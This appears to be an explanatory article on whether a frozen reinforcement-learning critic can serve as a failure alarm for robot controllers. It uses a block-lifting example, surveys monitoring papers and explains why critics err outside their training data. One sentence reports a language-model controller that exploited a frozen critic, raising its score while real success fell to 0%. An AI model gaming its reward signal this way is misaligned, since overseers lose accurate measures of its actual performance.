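# Training and Testing Phases in Learned Controllers, and Whether a Frozen Critic Can Judge Unfamiliar Observations

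## How a controller and its critic are trained and then frozen

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to act so as to collect a numerical reward. The resulting learned controller, also called a policy or an actor, is a function that takes an observation and outputs an action. It is nearly always a neural network. Many methods also train a second network, the critic or value function, to predict how much reward the controller will collect from then on. Engineers usually train both networks in one phase and then use the controller in a second phase, with its weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) fixed. In the second phase, they can discard the critic, or they can keep it with its weights fixed too and treat a low prediction as an alarm.

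The alarm is useful only if the prediction stays accurate when the controller gets into trouble, which often happens in situations that were absent from training. Researchers disagree about how far to trust a frozen critic in those situations and what to use instead.

### The lifting task

The running example is a robot arm that must lift a block off a table. Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, trained a controller for such an arm in a physics simulator and then ran it on a real Fetch robot.

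The state fully describes the situation by giving the positions and velocities of the robot's joints and of the block. The observation is what the controller receives, here a 100 by 100 pixel camera image with colour and depth. The action is four numbers, three for where the gripper should move next and one for the distance between its fingers. The reward is 1 when the block is within a small distance of a chosen point in the air and 0 otherwise. An episode is one attempt at the task.

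An observation can leave out information that a state must include. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, requires a state to contain everything from the past that helps to predict the future. A single camera image rarely does, since it does not show how fast the block is moving or how heavy it is. Engineers often use a short history of observations instead, which helps but may still leave out some of that information.

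### Values and the temporal-difference error

The return from time t onward is the sum of later rewards, each multiplied by a power of the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

A critic estimates the average of this quantity. There are two common versions, one for a state alone and one for a state together with the first action:

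V(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

Q(s,a) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a]

Suppose γ is 0.99 and an attempt ends as soon as the block reaches its target. If the arm always succeeds on the twentieth step, V at the start is 0.99¹⁹, about 0.83. If it succeeds half the time, V is about 0.41. V averages over chance events and the controller's later actions, so it is specific to one controller, and a clumsier controller in the same state has a lower V.

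Splitting the return into the next reward and everything after it gives the Bellman equation, which true values satisfy at every state:

V(s) = E[Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) | Sₜ = s]

A learned critic satisfies it only roughly. The gap on a single step is the temporal-difference error:

δₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)

If the critic outputs 0.80 while the gripper holds the block, and 0.30 one step later because the block has slipped, the error is 0 + 0.99 × 0.30 − 0.80, or about −0.50. Even a perfect critic produces errors on single steps because the world is noisy, but those errors average to zero. A small temporal-difference error shows that successive predictions are consistent with each other, but they can still be wrong. In the lifting task, for example, no reward arrives until the end, so a critic whose output starts far too high and grows by a factor of 1/0.99 at each step has an error of exactly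 zero until the last step.

### What the critic does in training, and what happens to it afterwards

A controller can learn without a critic if the algorithm makes the actions that came before high returns more probable after each batch of attempts. Lee explains that this method is noisy because a contact, a sensor reading or an exploratory movement can make two attempts that start almost identically end very differently. The critic supplies a baseline by predicting what will follow from each state. The algorithm compares what followed an action with this prediction, and the difference, called the advantage, shows whether the action did better than the controller usually does from that state.

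In each round of training in Lee's account, the current controller runs a batch of episodes. The algorithm computes advantages from a fixed snapshot of the critic, in the simplest case by using δₜ itself. It then adjusts the controller to make actions with positive advantages more probable. Finally, it fits the critic to the targets Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) by minimising squared error, discards the batch and starts again. In the example above, the movement that let the block slip has an advantage estimate of −0.50, so it becomes less likely. Pinto and colleagues used a variant in which the critic computes Q and the algorithm shifts the controller's output in whatever direction raises Q. That variant also stores and reuses past transitions.

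Once training ends, the controller can produce actions without the critic, and most projects drop it. Some critics could not run in use anyway, because they need information that is available only in training. Pinto and colleagues gave theirs the simulator's full state, which no camera supplies. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez (2026), in *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL*, did the same for a floating robot with eight thrusters. Their critic received sixteen numbers describing the true condition of every thruster, and the controller received none of them. With four thrusters faulty, the controller still reached its goal in 70.2% of episodes. In their design "only the actor is executed at test time", so the robot doesn't need the critic's extra inputs after training. Using this critic as a monitor would require the fault sensors that the design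 is meant to avoid. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that engineers can instead train a value function separately, from recorded states, actions and rewards, even for a controller that never had one.

Other projects keep the critic but use it for different purposes. The robot in *DexWAC* (2026) generates eight candidate movements and executes the one with the highest Q-value. In *PAVE* (2026), the critic scores recorded trajectories for later training and does no safety filtering while the robot is operating. Neither of these uses tests whether a low value is a reliable warning.

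Freezing the critic is safe only if the controller is frozen too. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on language models in which the controller kept learning against a frozen critic. The critic's score rose steadily while the controller's true success rate fell from 78% to 0%.

### How research came to separate training from testing

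The textbook reinforcement learning problem has no testing phase. A program keeps learning as it acts, and the reward it collects is its score. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, noted that researchers therefore often reported results on the same environments in which their programs had trained. Such scores could mean little. On Atari video games, the standard test of the period, a search method called Brute beat the best learning method of its day on 45 of 55 games, even though it optimises a fixed sequence of button presses and never looks at the screen. Researchers responded by adding randomness to the evaluation, for instance by repeating the previous action at random moments. A few had already proposed separating training from testing more cleanly. In 2009, Nouri and colleagues suggested fitting a Q function on one set of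 trajectories and scoring it on another, which tests the critic itself.

Zhang and colleagues built mazes in which a program collects good objects and avoids bad ones, with a maximum reward of 2.1 per maze. They trained programs on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes. Throughout training, a copy of each program ran on a separate set of test mazes without sending any updates back. Training reward reached the optimum in every case, but test reward varied widely, and programs trained on ten mazes did badly on new ones. Adding randomness did not reliably prevent or reveal this overfitting.

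Later that year Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which a character must reach a coin at the far end of a level. A random seed generates each level, so researchers can hold out as many as they like. After 256 million steps of training on 100 levels, a standard network solved 99.45% of those levels and 66.79% of unseen ones. With 500 training levels, the figures were 97.85% and 70.54%. With 16,000, they were 89.24% and 87.58%. The gap had nearly closed, but this took far more levels than earlier work had used. A follow-up, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), recommended 500 training levels and a held-out test set as standard practice.

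In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) trained controllers for robots and other physical tasks on one set of random seeds, which set the starting conditions, and tested them on another. They defined the generalisation gap as the average return over training seeds minus the average return over test seeds. A simulated arm that threw a ball into one box generalised after training on five seeds. When there were five boxes and a label identified the correct one, the arm still overfitted after training on a hundred seeds.

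These experiments measured controllers, not critics, and drew the test levels from the same source as the training levels, so the test levels were new but not unusual. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes overfitting, which is failure on new cases from the same distribution, from domain shift, which is failure when the distribution has changed. A frozen critic can suffer from both. An unfamiliar observation, meaning one that is very unlikely given the training data, is a case of domain shift.

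### Why engineers freeze the weights

Freezing a controller before use is an older practice than testing it on unseen levels. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, trace the practice from TD-Gammon through AlphaGo's victory at Go to controllers for stratospheric balloons and fusion reactors. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s, learned by playing itself and stopped learning when it competed. They observe that freezing suited these settings because the environment stayed the same, was easy to simulate accurately, or mattered only for a short time. But they argue that controllers that still receive a reward signal in use should keep learning.

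Freezing a controller makes its behaviour repeatable, so if the arm drops a block on Tuesday, an engineer can load the same weights on Wednesday and reproduce the fault. Testing before release also depends on fixed weights. Behdin and colleagues describe, but oppose, the argument that developers can test a fixed policy exhaustively, catalogue its failures and establish the limits of its performance before anyone relies on it, and that those results describe the product only as long as the weights do not change. Freezing also protects the controller from bad updates, which can occur when a failing sensor corrupts the learning signal. When the ride-hailing company Lyft deployed a matching algorithm that kept learning, its engineers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and they ran extensive live experiments before the global launch.

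Often there is also no reward to learn from. The simulator computes the distance between block and target at every step, but nothing in a real kitchen measures it. This affects monitoring too, because V needs only an input, whereas the temporal-difference error also needs the reward. In the lifting task, an engineer can set the reward to zero until the attempt ends, but this doesn't work when the reward depends on quantities that only a simulator measures.

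A controller with fixed weights may still behave differently than it did in training. During training, it usually picks actions at random around an average to explore, but on the finished robot, engineers often have it execute the average. Lee warns that these two ways of acting are not equivalent in general. The critic learned to predict the return of the randomised version, so its predictions can be slightly off for the finished robot even when the surroundings are the same as in training.

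### Four ways in which use can differ from training

Observations can change while the physics stays the same. Dust on the camera lens, for example, alters every image but leaves the block as easy to lift as before. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, call this a sensory anomaly. The danger is that the controller acts on a distorted image and, if the critic takes the same image as input, its forecast is based on that distortion too.

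The dynamics can change while the observations look normal. For example, a block filled with lead looks like an ordinary block until the gripper closes and pulls. Nasvytis and colleagues call such changes semantic anomalies. Altered gravity is the usual laboratory example. A critic that receives only the first image has no information about the block's weight, so its first prediction cannot reflect it. Evidence appears once the arm moves and the block does not follow.

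If the operator now wants the block handled gently, the task has changed, even though the images and physics may be ordinary. A frozen critic still predicts the old reward and may do so correctly, but even accurate predictions of that reward can't be used to detect the new task. Some apparent task changes are milder. Pinto and colleagues gave their networks the target position as an input, so a new target within the range used in training is just another input value.

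Finally, Rotman and colleagues include among the causes of mismatch a policy that drives itself into states that training never explored. For example, even when the camera, physics and task are unchanged, a small error in the grip can tilt the block. The next action suits an upright block, and a few steps later the arm is in a position that no training episode contained.

The four changes often occur together, as when a heavier block slips and the slip leads to new states. What counts as a change also depends on how broad the training was. Pinto and colleagues randomly varied textures, lighting, camera position and depth noise in the simulator so that real camera images would fall within the range of the controller's training images. Their controller worked on the real arm without any real training data.

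### Critics from fixed data and critics from interaction

Before it is frozen, a critic may learn by interaction or from a fixed dataset. Interaction helps correct its overestimates. If it overrates some way of gripping the block, the controller tries that grip, the block falls, and the next update lowers the value. A critic that learns from a fixed dataset cannot be corrected this way, because the controller does not try the grip during training. The standard procedure, fitted Q-iteration, trains Q(s,a) towards the target r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′), and the maximum may fall on an action absent from the data. The critic can therefore make extrapolation errors, which are errors on inputs that its data do not cover.

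The designer chooses the training data. In *PAVE*, the critic learns from trajectories the robot produced in use. Expert demonstrations are used to train only the controller, because adding them to the critic's data would change the distribution it learns from.

Freezing also ends correction for a critic trained by interaction, leaving it with only the coverage it gained during training. That coverage can be thin where a monitor needs it. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) describes robots that learned to grasp a bottle and a cube. Once the first grasp had become reliable in simulation, the controller rarely met a failure and forgot how to recover from one. The remedy was to displace the object artificially at random intervals after contact. The paper is about the controller, but a critic trained on the same late episodes would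 presumably also see few examples of a dropped object. Pinto and colleagues instead added examples of a held object, by starting half of all training episodes with the block already in the gripper.

### Scores, thresholds and rankings

At each step, a monitor uses its inputs to compute an anomaly score, a number that should be higher when something is wrong. If the critic's output V(s) is between 0 and 1, the simplest score is 1 − V(s). The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds an alarm threshold. Two quantities describe its performance: the share of bad episodes that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate, the share of normal or successful episodes that do.

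Rotman and colleagues, who worked on video streaming, describe how a threshold that is too low makes the system repeatedly switch from a good controller to its fallback, while one that is too high leaves the controller running after conditions have changed. False alarms are easy to trigger over many steps. If each normal step had a 1% chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, 63% of normal hundred-step episodes would contain at least one false alarm. Designers therefore often wait for several crossings in a row. In *CaPtain* (2026), a training method for robot-controlling agents, the critic ends an episode early only after V has stayed below 0.02 for five consecutive requests. The method exempts hard tasks and a 5% control group from this rule.

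AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Before the main training began, the critic in CaPtain reached an AUROC of 0.907 on held-out data. The meaning of such a figure depends on which cases count as bad. Nasvytis and colleagues count an altered environment as bad whether or not the controller fails in it, but evaluating a failure monitor requires failed episodes as the bad cases.

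A small invented example shows why ranking and threshold are separate matters. Two monitors each score four successful lifts and four failed ones.

- Monitor A gives the successes 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, and the failures 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80.
- Monitor B gives the successes 0.10, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.70, and the failures 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.80.

| Threshold | A: failures caught | A: false alarms | B: failures caught | B: false alarms |
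|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.75 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.45 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.15 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

At a threshold of 0.90, both monitors are useless. Lowering it to 0.45 makes A perfect, because A scores every failure above every success (AUROC 1). B scores the failure above the success in 8 of the 16 possible pairs (AUROC 0.5). No threshold catches more than one of B's failures without also stopping at least half of the successful lifts, because B's score lacks the information needed to separate them.

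Critics often have the opposite fault, a good ranking on a misleading scale, which is much easier to repair. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) tracked one critic during training on language-model tasks. The critic's average prediction matched the average return within about 20 steps, and by step 200 it already ranked attempts. Its values did not yet work as probabilities, so a threshold of 0.5 would not have meant an even chance of success. The paper concludes that the threshold has to be fitted on the critic that will be deployed, because a threshold from an earlier checkpoint belongs to a different scale.

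## The case for using a frozen critic as an alarm

The main argument for monitoring with the critic is that it predicts whether the attempt will succeed, which is what the operator wants to know. Suppose someone puts a red tablecloth under the robot arm. Every camera image now differs from the training images, but the arm may lift blocks as well as before. A monitor that measures how unusual the images are would raise an alarm on every attempt, while a good critic's output would hardly change because the tablecloth does not affect the outcome.

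Novelty can also be absent when a robot fails in a way it has often failed before, as *Asking for Help* (Gokmen, Ho and Khansari, 2023) points out. Harmless moments, such as one object hiding another, can look very unusual.

There is a mathematical version of the argument. Let Y be 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let p be the probability of success given everything observed so far. A monitor that outputs the number f has an expected squared error of

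E[(f − Y)²] = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term is pure chance, which no monitor can remove, so the best possible output is f = p. If the only reward is 1 for success and there is no discounting, p is also the value of the current situation under the controller. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) proves a general form of this result. Learning to predict success accurately is therefore the same problem as learning a value function.

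They tested the idea on vision-language-action models (VLAs), large robot controllers that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Their monitor learned from temporal-difference errors, as a critic does. They compared it with SAFE, an earlier failure detector that learns directly from the outcome. With the same recurrent network and inputs, and on tasks absent from the monitor's training data, critic-style training raised the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.83 for one simulated robot and from 0.57 to 0.68 for a real Franka arm. On a second real arm, another version of SAFE did better, scoring 0.83 against at most 0.73 for critic-style training. The proof applies to the true value function, which a learned critic only approximates. On the Franka arm, the same monitor scored 0.80 on tasks it had trained on and 0.68 on new ones.

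Using a frozen critic can also save computation and engineering work. A controller trained by Q-learning acts by computing a Q-value for every available action and choosing the highest, so the critic already runs at every step and a monitor can use its output without running it again. The saving is smaller for other controllers. Many robots learn by imitating demonstrations, which produces no critic, so engineers have to train one separately. They can often reuse the demonstrations, but some methods also need recorded failures, which take robot time to collect.

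### Three signals in the critic's output

Suppose the critic predicts how many steps remain until the block is in place. A monitor can raise an alarm because this prediction is high (a low value), because it has risen (a fall in value), or because it has dropped by less than the time that has passed (a progress mismatch). The invented cases below show how these signals differ. The low-value alarm sounds when the critic predicts more than 50 remaining steps.

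| Situation | Steps remaining | Ten steps later | Low value | Fall in value | Progress mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal lift | 40 | 30 | no | no | no |
| Arm stuck beside the block | 40 | 40 | no | no | alarm |
| Block slips | 40 | 45 | no | alarm | alarm |
| Arm starts far away but moves well | 70 | 60 | alarm | no | no |

A low value can mean that the task has just begun. The value does not fall when the robot is stuck, so an alarm based on a fall would miss that failure. A progress mismatch detects both the slip and the stuck arm, but it also flags a slow robot that would have succeeded.

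### Low values

Gokmen and colleagues used a low-value alarm on a mobile robot that had learned to open latched doors by imitation. They gave each recorded run a final reward of +1 for success or −1 for failure and discounted it backwards through the run. States just before a failure therefore had returns near −1, while states early in any run had returns near 0. This helps separate a task that is going badly from one that has barely started. In one run, the value stayed positive while the door swung open, then dropped below −0.3 when the robot's elbow was about to hit the door frame, and the robot stopped and asked for help.

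Gokmen and colleagues report that, over more than 2,000 real runs, the monitor caught 81% of failures and raised false alarms in 14% of successful runs, and that 86% of its alarms were correct. These figures are consistent only if about half of the evaluated runs were failures. Their controller failed in about 15% of runs. At that failure rate, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, about half of the alarms would be false.

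### Falls in value

If every step carries the same penalty until the goal, the value rises at each step of an efficient route. In *OIL-AD*, Wang, Erfani and colleagues (2024) used this property to monitor taxis in Chengdu, ships off Australia and a simulated lunar lander. They had records of normal behaviour but no rewards, so they could not train a critic in the usual way. Instead they trained a network to imitate the normal actions and treated its raw score for each action as a Q-value. V was the average of these scores, weighted by each action's probability. A second training objective pushed V to rise along every normal trajectory.

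In use, the monitor computes the rank correlation between V and time over a sliding window of recent steps. The correlation is 1 if V rises at every step and lower if V ever falls. The monitor also measures how far the Q-value of each chosen action is below the highest Q-value available. It raises an alarm when the two numbers together fall outside the range found in normal behaviour.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on anomalies that included detours, random actions and sensor noise. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of anomalies caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The method scored 98% or more on the lunar lander and about 80% on the taxis, but only 40% to 46% on the ships, which had many destinations and no roads to follow. It still beat every method it was compared with on all three. Training on the rising-value objective alone gave an average F1 score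 of 36%, against 74% for both objectives together, so falls in value contributed only part of the result.

They also checked the accuracy of the recovered values in a small grid-world taxi game, where they could estimate the true values by repeated play. The correlation between recovered and true values was 0.945 for expert agents and 0.745 for anomalous agents, which took six random actions during a trip. The recovered values therefore accounted for about 89% of the variation in the true values on expert trips and about 56% on anomalous ones (the squares of the correlations). They remained informative during abnormal behaviour, but were less accurate on the trips that a monitor is supposed to catch.

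### Comparing progress with an earlier prediction

*To Err is Robotic* (Du, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) presents the most explicit answer to the problem of unfamiliar observations. Its method, Bellman-Guided Retrials, adds a value function to a robot that has learned from demonstrations. When the value function indicates too little progress, the robot withdraws its arm and tries again differently.

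The value function is trained on the same demonstrations as the controller. Du and colleagues assume that each demonstration ends in success, and they assign a reward of 0 to the final state and −1 to every other state. Without discounting, the value of a state is then minus the number of steps the demonstrator still needed, so a state 40 steps from the end has a value of −40. Du and colleagues gave the network only camera images and withheld the arm's position so that it would have to estimate progress from the images.

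If the robot works as efficiently as the demonstrator, the value should rise by k over k steps. The alarm sounds when it has risen by less:

V(sₜ₋ₖ) > V(sₜ) − k

Suppose the critic predicts that 40 steps remain, so V is −40. Ten steps later it should predict 30, but the block has slipped and it predicts 45. The right-hand side is −45 − 10 = −55. Since −40 is greater than −55, the alarm sounds. If the critic had predicted 30, both sides would have been −40 and the alarm would not have sounded.

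The test is closely related to the temporal-difference error. Adding up the errors over k steps cancels all the predictions in between and leaves

V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋ₖ) − k

In the example this is −45 + 40 − 10 = −15, so the robot has lost 15 steps against the demonstrator's pace. The alarm sounds whenever the sum is negative. A small error of this kind is weak evidence that a critic is accurate, but the method relies on large errors, which show that something has gone wrong.

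Taken literally, the inequality would raise an alarm whenever the robot fell a single step behind. Du and colleagues therefore had the network output a probability distribution over 50 levels of progress, each covering 2% of the task. They computed the distribution of the change in progress and raised an alarm only if its mean plus two standard deviations fell short of the expected change. They usually set k to 20, or one second of robot time.

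The earlier prediction is meant to make the test robust. Du and colleagues acknowledge that an unfamiliar observation can mislead a failure detector just as it misleads the controller. But if the robot has just made its mistake, the state from a second ago was probably still familiar, so the prediction made then is a sound reference. In their experiments, unfamiliar mistakes changed the current prediction so sharply that its mismatch with the earlier one was easy to detect.

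This protects only one side of the comparison. If the critic wrongly predicts 30 remaining steps after the slip, the alarm doesn't go off, so the method still fails with critics that rate failures highly. The protection also lasts only k steps, or about one second, after the robot enters unfamiliar states. After that, both predictions come from unfamiliar observations, so the earlier one is no longer a reliable reference point.

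Du and colleagues tested the method on four tasks:

- In simulation, a robot lifted a shower caddy after an invisible barrier had blocked some of the places where it could grip.
- A simulated robot lifted assorted objects, including ten it had never encountered and a set chosen because the original controller did badly on them.
- A real Franka arm lifted toy kitchen objects, some of them wrapped in slippery plastic film.
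- The same type of arm opened the door of a tool cabinet.

The method raised average success by more than 20 percentage points in simulation and by more than 50 on the real robot, with 20 real-robot trials per setting. It more than doubled the success rate on the cabinet door. In one typical failure, the wrist camera moved so far that the object left the image. The original controller rarely recovered from this, but the monitor quickly triggered a retry.

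Any robot that retries will succeed more often, so Du and colleagues also tested one that withdrew its arm at regular intervals, set by the average length of a demonstration. The critic-based alarm did better than these regular retries in all but one setting, even without the feature that steers new attempts away from earlier mistakes. On the simulated lifting tasks, the original controller took 205 steps on average, the regular retries took 206, the alarm alone took 174 and the full method took 162. Steering mattered most for the shower caddy, where the robot otherwise kept trying the blocked grips.

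The gains show that the alarm was useful, but not how often it was right. A false alarm here causes only a brief withdrawal, and Du and colleagues did not count recovery time against the step limit in simulation. The same alarm might be impractical on a machine that has to shut down every time the alarm goes off.

### Comparing progress with a timetable

In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) instead compare predicted progress with elapsed time. They label each moment of a successful demonstration with the share of the demonstration's time that remains, then fit a linear function that predicts this share from the internal activations of a VLA called π0.5. If successful runs last 100 steps on average, 40% of the time should remain at step 60. If the function predicts 70%, the anomaly score is the difference, 0.30. The function is a simple critic, since Du and colleagues'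 value function also predicts remaining time, on a different scale.

On 600 simulated runs, half of them failures, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.909. When the researchers trained it on three tasks and tested it on three others, it reached 0.900. Two detectors that look for unusual images dropped from 0.88 and 0.87 to 0.67 and 0.66 in the same test. The argument from harmless novelty predicts this pattern, because a new task looks different whether or not the robot can do it. However, some of the monitor's success may come from elapsed time alone, since a run that lasts far longer than average gets a high score whatever the activations contain.

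The monitor was also slow. With the threshold set to allow false alarms in 5% of successful runs, it had caught none of the failures a quarter of the way through the episode, 19% by halfway and 64% by the end. On a real robot, its AUROC for individual moments averaged 0.78 but ranged from 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy to 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, which is worse than guessing. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spilled beans take up too little of the image to change the activations much. The monitor's computation took 0.026 milliseconds, compared with 550 for a large external model that also estimates progress.

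### Predicting safety violations

Expected reward and safety can come apart. A robot that usually lifts the block but sometimes hits a bystander may have a high value. A safety critic addresses this by predicting the chance of a violation. Thananjeyan and colleagues used one in Recovery RL (2020), a method for preventing accidents while a controller is still learning. If c is 1 when a violation occurs and 0 otherwise, their critic learns to satisfy

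Q_risk(s,a) = E[c + (1 − c)γQ_risk(s′,a′)]

The equation for estimating risk has the same form as the Bellman equation for reward, except that the prediction stops at the first violation. When the estimated risk of an action exceeds a threshold, a separate recovery controller takes over.

An ordinary critic may already contain much of this information. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif et al., 2023) predicted violations from the Q-values of agents that had finished training. At each step, its monitor rounds the Q-values of all available actions, and it groups states with the same rounded values. In a cart-and-pole balancing task, this reduced 424,962 recorded states to 1,659 groups. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then estimates the probability of a violation from the groups visited so far. The alarm sounds when the upper end of the confidence interval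 around that estimate reaches 50%.

The researchers tested the monitor on 1,000 new runs of each task.

| Task | Violation | Violations predicted | False alarms | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Cart leaves the permitted track | 99 of 99 | 11 | 104 steps |
| Driving a weak car up a hill | Car crosses the left border | 132 of 132 | 2 | 74 steps |
| Driving on a highway | Collision | 40 of 59 | 46 | 3 steps |

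The monitor performed very well on the two simpler tasks, but on the highway it missed a third of collisions, and about half of its alarms were false. The forest also needed examples of failure, and its training data included between 215 and 279 unsafe runs for each task. The test runs came from the same simulators as the training runs, so the experiment shows that frozen Q-values can carry early signs of a violation under familiar conditions, but it does not test them under unfamiliar ones. The monitor ignored any pattern of Q-values that was absent from the forest's training data, though Zolfagharian and colleagues mention stopping the agent as a more cautious alternative.

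### A fixed value model on current robots

The strongest recent evidence comes from *Back on Track*, in which Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a fixed value model to monitor π0.5 on ten simulated kitchen tasks. They trained the model on 200 recorded runs of each task, labelled only as successes or failures. It predicts a liveness value, which measures how close the controller is to finishing and ranges from −1 near completion to +1 far from it. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026), which introduced this value, gives the example of a robot that grasps an object and then drops it. The value falls when the robot grasps the object and rises again when the object slips.

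Since the liveness value is poor at the start of every run, a fixed threshold would cause constant early alarms. Crosby and colleagues therefore used a lenient threshold at first and tightened it over the first 120 frames. They also averaged the outputs of five networks over three consecutive steps. On four of the tasks, using a fixed threshold instead lowered the success rate by 8.5 percentage points, and using a single network instead of five lowered it by 8.3.

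After an alarm, a planner tests short sequences of movements in a learned simulator and chooses the one that leads to the best predicted values. The robot carries out the first few movements before π0.5 resumes control. To measure the effect, the researchers ran every episode twice from the same starting point and random seed, once with the monitor and once without. The two runs were identical until the first alarm, so the researchers could see what would have happened if the planner had not intervened.

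The alarm sounded in 94% of the runs that would have failed and 16% of those that would have succeeded. Given how often the controller failed, roughly seven in ten of the runs with an alarm would have failed. Over 3,000 pairs of runs, the interventions turned 369 failures into successes and 102 successes into failures, which raised the success rate from 72.6% to 81.5%. In a comparison on the same four tasks, interventions based on the liveness value rescued 211 failures and spoiled 38 successes, while those based on a value function of the type built for the robot controller π*0.6 rescued 152 failures and spoiled 120 successes.

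The value model also still detected failures after the controller changed. After the researchers retrained π0.5 on its own successful runs, the old monitor caught 87.8% of the new controller's failures on a task with a drawer and a bowl, compared with 86.8% of the original controller's failures.

The complete system raised a real Franka arm's success rate at opening a lunchbox from 40% to 60%. The alarm did not go off in 16 of 50 runs, and all 16 succeeded. All 20 failures followed at least one alarm, so the remaining problem was recovery rather than detection.

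The training runs and the main test runs had the same range of starting positions, so the 94% figure applies to familiar conditions. Crosby and colleagues also made the disturbances 50% larger without changing the value model. The system raised success from 44.5% to 62.5% with larger changes to the arm's starting position, and from 62.5% to 74.0% with larger changes to the positions of objects. The value model was therefore still useful somewhat beyond its training range, although the test measured success, not the share of failures the alarm caught.

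A critic may not need to be accurate far beyond the range of states it saw in training. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026), which concerns robots that must stay upright, argues this for states from which the robot can no longer recover. If the critic is accurate wherever recovery is still possible, the alarm can sound before the robot reaches unfamiliar states. The argument holds only if the critic treats unexplored states as unrecoverable, which ordinary training does not ensure.

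## The case against: why critics err away from their training data

Training corrects a critic only on the inputs in its data. Its output for any other input is a by-product of those corrections, and can be high even when the robot is about to fail. Most of the evidence for this comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try out actions itself.

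### Outputs where there are no data

Suppose that a critic's only input is the height of the block in the gripper, and that the recorded attempts had average returns of 0.2 at 0 cm, 0.5 at 10 cm and 0.8 at 20 cm. A straight line through these points gives 1.1 at 30 cm, although no return can exceed 1. A curve that levels off after the last point gives 0.8. Both fit the recordings equally well, so the prediction depends on which kind of function the engineer chose. The true value may be close to 0 if the arm cannot hold the block steady at 30 cm.

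A neural network involves the same kind of choice, but it is harder to see. Each weight affects the output for many inputs, so an update on a familiar image also shifts the output for unfamiliar ones. The size of that shift depends on the network's architecture, starting weights and the order of the training examples.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) proved an exact version of this in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, for a critic that is a table with one entry for each state and action. Q-learning on fixed recordings converges to the right values for a slightly different world, where any action missing from the recordings ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its initial entry in the table. An untried grip is therefore worth 0 if the programmer filled the table with zeros, or 100 if the programmer filled it with hundreds.

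Extrapolation error also has causes other than missing data in their account. The recordings may contain too few repetitions of a chance event. If a grip holds seven times in ten but held in all three recorded attempts, the critic learns that it always holds. Training also weights each situation by how often it appears, so the network fits common situations better than rare ones. This matters for a monitor because a competent controller's recordings contain few failures.

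Nothing described so far explains why critics tend to overestimate rather than underestimate. That tendency comes from the way they learn from their own predictions.

### How one error spreads

Q-learning trains each value towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Suppose the discount is 0.9 and the arm has reached a state B with no reward so far. The recordings contain only one action from B, a slow lift worth 5. A fast jerk, which is not in the recordings, is truly worth 2 because it often shakes the block loose, but the critic happens to score it 9.

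| | Correct value | Value the critic learns |
|---|---|---|
| Best action in state B | 5 | 9 |
| Recorded action that leads to B | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| Recorded action one step earlier | 4.05 | 7.29 |

The critic gets the last two rows wrong even though they concern recorded actions in recorded states. More recordings of those two actions would not help, because the network would only fit the wrong targets more closely. The overestimate shrinks from 4 to 3.6 to 3.24, but it is 80% of the correct value at every step.

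Training a prediction on another prediction is called bootstrapping. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, gave a bound on how the error accumulates. If eₖ is the critic's total error after k rounds of training and bₖ is the new error made in round k, then

eₖ(s,a) ≤ bₖ(s,a) + γ maxₐ′ E[eₖ₋₁(s′,a′)]

Each round therefore carries over the worst error at the next step, reduced only by the discount, and adds a new error. This new error is likely to be large for unseen actions, because training never directly reduces it there.

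In one experiment in a small grid world, the goal was in the bottom-left corner, but the recordings came from a controller that walked to the bottom right with a few random moves. Ordinary Q-learning carried large errors from the rarely visited squares into the well-covered ones. Restricting its maximum to actions with enough support in the recordings kept the errors mostly where the data were thin.

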